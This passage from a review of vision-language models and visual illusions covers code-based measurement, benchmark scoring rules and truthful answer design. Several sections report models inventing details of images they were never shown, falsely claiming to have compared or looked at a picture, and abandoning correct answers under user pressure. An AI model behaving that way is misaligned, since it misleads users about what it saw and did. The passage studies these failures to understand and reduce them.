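A model that can run code can measure the picture instead of estimating from its visual tokens. If the code can open the original file, it can also use detail that is lost when the software shrinks the image or the encoder compresses it.

*PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 write and run Python programs, look at the results and write more code if needed. One example is an altered Ebbinghaus figure whose central circles clearly differ in size. Without code, a standard model gave the textbook answer that they were the same size. With code, the system picked out the circles, calculated their sizes and answered correctly.

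This is only one figure, but code also raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on a larger set of simple visual puzzles, from 48.1% to 79.2%. In one puzzle, the model had to count nested squares. Its program found ten outlines, and the model worked out that each square had an inner and an outer one, which gave the correct answer of five. Code is well suited to clean drawings like these puzzles and most classical illusions.

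Suppose the two squares in the checker shadow illusion both have a grey value of 120, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the picture is a JPEG. JPEG compression slightly changes the values of individual pixels, so comparing one pixel from each square could show a difference that isn't in the original drawing. A program would measure the squares more reliably by averaging a patch of 20 × 20 pixels from the middle of each, away from its edges and any printed letter.

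Suppose the averages are 119.6 and 120.5. To decide whether the difference of 0.9 is real, the program needs an estimate of the error. If compression typically changes a pixel by 2 levels and the errors are independent, the average of 400 pixels has an error of about

2 / √400 = 0.1

and a difference of 0.9 would look real. But JPEG compresses the picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and errors within a block can be related. If all the pixels in a block shared the same error, the patch would contain only about 400/64 = 6.25 independent values. The error in each average would then be 2/√6.25 = 0.8, and the error in the difference would be 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1. The measured difference of 0.9 would be well within that error, while a difference of 10 would not.

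Wang and Wang found that models handle small differences in colour badly. Their system for Task II, on real-world illusions and anomalies, could read the colour at a chosen point. In one case it returned grey values of 143 and 144, and the model classed them as "effectively the same". Wang and Wang treat this as a failure to act on the evidence. In other cases, compression had made identical colours differ slightly, and the model wrongly treated the difference as real. No fixed threshold for ignoring a difference suits every picture, but the program could estimate the noise by comparing several patches within the same square.

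Code can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose both Müller-Lyer shafts are 300 pixels long, with fins 40 pixels long at an angle of 45 degrees. The outward fins extend about 28 pixels beyond each end of their shaft. A program that measures the full width of each black shape would get about 357 pixels for the figure with outward fins and 300 for the one with inward fins. It would then wrongly report that the shaft with outward fins is longer, as the illusion suggests. To avoid this, the program has to measure only the dark pixels along the row that contains the shaft.

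Finally, the model has to use the tool and accept the result. According to Vo and colleagues, overconfidence leads models to use their tools too little. Wang and Wang's system often drew a correct reference line and then gave an answer that contradicted it. A program that turned the measurement directly into an answer would prevent this contradiction, but Task I banned that approach. There seems to be no published test of measurement code on a full set of original and altered illusions with matched controls.

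### Training on altered pairs

Sun and colleagues propose training models to reverse their answer when the relevant part of a picture changes. *CF-VLM* (2025) describes a broadly similar method. An image generator makes small edits to ordinary scenes, and the model learns to tell the edited scenes from the originals and to recognise which small changes matter. The method is meant to improve models' understanding of detail and of cause and effect, rather than their answers about illusions.

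Such training may not carry over to new illusions, though the evidence comes from hidden pictures. *SMSP* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500 pictures containing hidden characters. The model improved on about 1,100 other pictures from the same collection, but did about as well as before on pictures that hid other kinds of pattern. It had apparently learned to find characters rather than to look for overall shapes.

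The paper's main method keeps the model's weights fixed and gives it several adjusted versions of each picture, some of which show the hidden shape more clearly. This worked better than training, even on the hidden characters. As with blurring, changing the picture helped the model use an ability it already had.

Khangaonkar and colleagues trained on inconsistent views of a room, and this likewise helped far more with that task than with related ones. It is also unclear how far the gains from weakening a model's priors extend beyond the topics used in training.

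Watanabe's public drawing program could generate classical illusions for training, but a training set would also need figures whose compared parts really differ. If the set had ten of these for every genuine illusion, as VI-Probe does, a model could score well by learning to always answer "different".

Rewarding the model only when it gets both pictures in a pair right would discourage it from ignoring the pictures. If "different" is the right answer for only one picture in each pair, a model that ignores the pictures and answers "different" with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 25%, and it is zero if the model always gives the same answer.

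To test whether the training carries over to new illusions, researchers would have to leave whole illusions out of the training set, not just some drawings of each one. They could train a model on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, then test it on genuine and altered versions of the Ponzo and Poggendorff figures. If accuracy rose on both versions, the model would probably have become better at comparing what is in the picture. If accuracy rose on the altered figures but fell on the genuine ones, the model would have learned only to avoid the textbook answer when a figure looks like a famous illusion.

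## What a truthful answer would say

Suppose a model sees a genuine Müller-Lyer figure, with the outward fins on the upper line, and answers, "They are the same length." The reply is true, but whether it earns a point depends on the benchmark.

### One reply under three scoring rules

A model shown two equal lines that look unequal may answer only "same length." VI-Probe (Sun and colleagues) would mark this correct, because it treats the measured fact as the right answer. GVIL (Zhang and colleagues) would count it as a "no-illusion" answer. GVIL describes such answers as faithful to reality, but its main measure is the share of human-like answers, which this one lowers. For a genuine illusion, Ullman gives a point if the answer reports the illusory appearance or says that there is an illusion. "Same length" does neither, so it scores 0 under his written rule, although he grants that a model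 answering this way might be more objective than people.

| Reply | VI-Probe | GVIL | Ullman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are the same length." | Right | No illusion | 0 |
| "The upper line is longer." | Wrong | Human-like | 1 |
| "The upper line looks longer, but they are the same length." | Depends on which half the model keeps | Depends on which half the model keeps | 1 |

(The GVIL entries assume that the model also calls the lines equal when the fins are missing.)

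The third reply is the most informative, but only Ullman's rule allows for it. The choice of rule can also reverse a finding. Larger models gave more human-like answers in GVIL, but on its same-or-different question, VI-Probe's rule would score that improvement as a decline.

Even the measured fact can be unclear when a picture shows a scene. Shinozaki and colleagues discuss a question from IllusionVQA, "Which car is the largest?", about cars that cover equal areas of the image but stand at different distances. The benchmark's answer is that they are all the same size. But on a real road, a car that is twice as far away as another and looks just as long in the photograph must be twice as long. Both answers are true, so a truthful reply has to say whether it means size in the image or size in the scene.

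### Four claims in one answer

An answer about an illusion can contain four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What the image measures | "Both lines are 300 pixels long." | A measurement of the image file |
| How it looks to people | "Most people see the upper line as longer." | Answers from people who saw this drawing |
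| How it looks to the model | "The upper line looks longer to me." | Evidence that the fins change how the model represents the lengths |
| How the model found out | "I compared the two lines." | A record of the measurement, or answers that change when the lengths change |

A textbook account of an illusion isn't quite enough to support a claim about what people see in a particular drawing. Fewer than a third of participants in Shinozaki and colleagues' study saw a difference between the bars in the Ponzo drawing they were shown. A model's answer that most people see one bar as longer would have been wrong for that drawing, although it is right for the famous figure.

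"The upper line looks longer" is ambiguous because it can be a true report about people but an unsupported one about the model. The same ambiguity affects FILM, which prompts models to report how the figure "appears subjectively to you" but scores them on how it appears to people. A model unaffected by the surrounding circles would be marked wrong for accurately reporting that the two red circles appeared equal. Shinozaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that models fully grasp the difference between "appears" and "is".

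Evidence from inside a model can count against its claim about how something looks to it. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* reports that models encode the slanted line's true direction accurately and that the error arises in the late layers of the language part. If that is right, a model that wrote "the line seems to me to point at the fifth dot" would be describing a mistake in its answer as a feature of what it saw. The evidence is incomplete, because the model may not use the direction it encodes.

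If researchers found that the fins distort a model's encoding of length, this would support a claim about how the model processes images, not what it experiences. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that similar reports from people and models are not evidence of similar perceptual experience or consciousness. Ullman prefers not to argue about subjective experience. He keeps the word "illusion" for models partly because it comes from a word meaning to mock or deceive, a meaning that doesn't require the model to feel anything.

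### Whether a model should share human illusions

Some researchers value human-like illusions as a sign of shared processing. Ullman argues that if a system could have learned many different algorithms but is fooled by the same pictures as people, it may have learned an algorithm like theirs. He doesn't hold every system to this standard, since people may not want a self-driving car to make human misjudgements. The argument is weaker for VLMs, which may have learned the human answer from descriptions of the illusions.

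Zhang and colleagues see shared illusions as useful for communication between people and machines. Two people looking at the checker shadow will agree on which square "the darker square" means, although the two squares have identical pixels. A robot that compared only pixel values couldn't tell which one they meant. But Shinozaki and colleagues point out that a machine can understand the phrase without being fooled, if it knows how the figure looks to people.

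When a VLM is used for measurement, a human-like illusion is an error. People are starting to use VLMs to read medical images and technical drawings and to help with measurements, according to a study of the Watanabe illusion. A model that judged the size of a tumour by the size of the tissue around it would be dangerous, even if people make the same mistake.

These aims conflict less than the scoring rules do. A model with information about both the pixel values and how the squares look to people can pick out "the darker square" and still report that the two squares have the same grey value. It can do both without being susceptible to the illusion. Whether it is susceptible matters mainly to researchers who use models to study vision.

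### "I looked at the picture"

Models often describe pictures that nobody gave them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and put the questions to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases. With extra instructions of the kind benchmarks commonly add, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images.

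A sentence such as "I can see that the fins point outward" is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture. Accuracy is not much better evidence. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions with images and 25% by guessing without them has kept nearly a third of its accuracy.

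*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't show whether an answer used the image, so it compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. For illusions, this comparison isn't enough, and a fake illusion is the better test. A model that used the picture only to recognise the Müller-Lyer figure might change its answer if the picture disappeared, but "I compared the lines" would still be false.

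Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does so little to discourage answers that ignore the image. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores the image pays an extra penalty of

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures how uncertain the answer is given what follows the bar, so the difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 99% of the Müller-Lyer figures in the training data have equal lines, and that the image always settles the matter. The extra penalty for always expecting "equal" is then

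−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits

per question. If half of the figures were fakes, it would be 1 bit, about twelve times as much. The same calculation applies to a model that looks only long enough to recognise the figure.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach a model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained models to decline the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also declined some valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of the time in four runs with one model.

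Some newer models already decline to answer much more often. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models 1,000 questions with a black image in place of the real one. In 93–98% of cases, the two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or said the image was blank, whereas Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. In 28.1% of cases across all nine models, the blank image clearly affected the model's word probabilities, but the model still invented an answer. About 80% of those answers gave no hint that anything was wrong.

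Hong and Quan also found that larger models of the same generation invented answers more often. The rate rose from 25.5% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% for the 72B version. However, they ran the largest models in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones at higher precision, so size may not be the only cause.

### When the text contradicts the picture

A truthful answer also has to distinguish what the picture shows from what somebody has written about it. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They gave ten models each picture with a matching description, a false one or an irrelevant passage, and warned the models that the text might be wrong.

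On the everyday photographs, false descriptions cut the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 79% to 29%. Claude Haiku fell from 50% to 26% and GPT-4o from 78% to 71%, while Claude Sonnet stayed at about 67%. When the picture and the false text led to different answers and the model gave one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 10%. Telling models which source to focus on made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of cases when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

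Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", but their task can't reveal the opposite bias, because it always asks about the picture. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with conflicting captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four open models either what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting the caption, and often named what was in the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL handled both questions fairly well on most of the five sets of images but tended to repeat the caption on two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The pictures in those two sets are only 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may explain why the model repeated the caption.

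Hua and colleagues trained linear probes that could recover both the pictured object and the captioned one from the models' internal states. Another probe distinguished matching from mismatched pairs with nearly perfect accuracy in the final layers. The models therefore contained the information needed to answer "The caption says cat, but the picture shows a dog", though, as with the extra legs, they may not have been able to use it.

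Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested whether models answer more accurately when they describe a picture before seeing misleading text. They used 499 pictures that defy common sense, each with a question and a false sentence supporting the usual answer. In the two-step version, the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call then received the description and the sentence, with instructions to favour the description if it was confident. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

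| Model | Picture and question only | With the false sentence | Description first, then the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 58.8 |

GPT-5.1's results fit the idea that text overrides the picture, but the other five models did better with the false sentence than without it. The prompt that contained the sentence also told the models to give the picture priority, which may explain the improvement. The wording of the false sentence also mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% on those pictures without any two-step procedure.

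It is also odd that the second call helped, because the only new information it received was false. GPT-5.1's descriptions scored 49.7% when Lai and Huang graded them as answers, and the second call raised this to 84.2%. The second call may have turned a rambling description into a direct answer, or the false sentence may have shown which detail of the description mattered. Since the text in this test was always wrong, the instruction to prefer the description was almost certain to help. A fair test would include pictures that the model misreads but the text describes correctly.

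### When the user is wrong

Users make false claims about pictures as well. In Watanabe's instruction ladder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly accepted a false statement about two lines unless the fins pointed the other way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness with clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user, phrased as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, an appeal to authority or a claim that others agreed. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer, in per cent.

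| Model | Bare statement | Firm conviction | All five, in the first message | All five, after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.9 | 17.9 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 30.8 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 10.8 |

(The first two columns are for the first message only.)

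For most models, a plain assertion changed the answer far more effectively than an expression of confidence. A model may take "The clock shows 4:10" as part of the question, whereas "I'm certain that it shows 4:10" marks the claim as one person's opinion. Some answers may have changed because the model was guessing, rather than because of the user's pressure. On the pathology slides, the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, so a model that guessed would have been right half the time and had little basis for keeping its answer. Asking the same questions again without any pressure would show how many answers change anyway.

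When Islam and colleagues restored the models' original reasoning about the mathematical figures, the models returned to the right answer in 79.2% of the cases where they had adopted a wrong one. They conclude that the altered reasoning produces the wrong answer. That is plausible, but the original reasoning already leads to the right answer, which would make that answer easy to repeat.

A false claim can cause similar errors when it appears to come from the model itself. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement about the picture at the start of a model's reasoning, on questions the model could otherwise answer. The models adopted the false claim 46.0% of the time, although the picture was still available. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they answered correctly at least 93% of the time. A model that starts its reasoning by recalling a textbook fact could likewise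 fail to check it against the picture.

### Three model answers

Suppose a model can run code and somebody asks which line is longer in a genuine Müller-Lyer figure. A good answer would be:

> Neither shaft is longer. I measured both with a program, leaving out the fins, and each is 300 pixels long. Most people see the upper one as longer because its fins point outward, an effect called the Müller-Lyer illusion.

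This answer contains three of the four claims. It omits the claim about how the lines look to the model, for which the model has no evidence. The user can check the claim about method, because a program leaves a record. Without running code, the model could truthfully answer that the drawing looks like the Müller-Lyer figure, whose lines are normally equal, and that it has not measured this copy. An answer from memory is honest if the model presents it as one.

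For a fake version in which the upper line really is longer, the answer should change:

> The upper line is longer. Its shaft is 360 pixels long, and the lower one is 300. The drawing resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, but the lines in that figure are equal.

Mentioning the illusion is useful here because a reader who knows the famous figure might otherwise suspect a mistake.

For the duck-rabbit, somebody might ask what animal the drawing shows:

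> The drawing can be a duck or a rabbit. It shows one head with two long projections, which can be the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears. People usually see one animal at a time, but neither answer is more correct than the other.

If the user insists that the drawing shows only a rabbit, the model can agree that the rabbit is there without withdrawing the duck.
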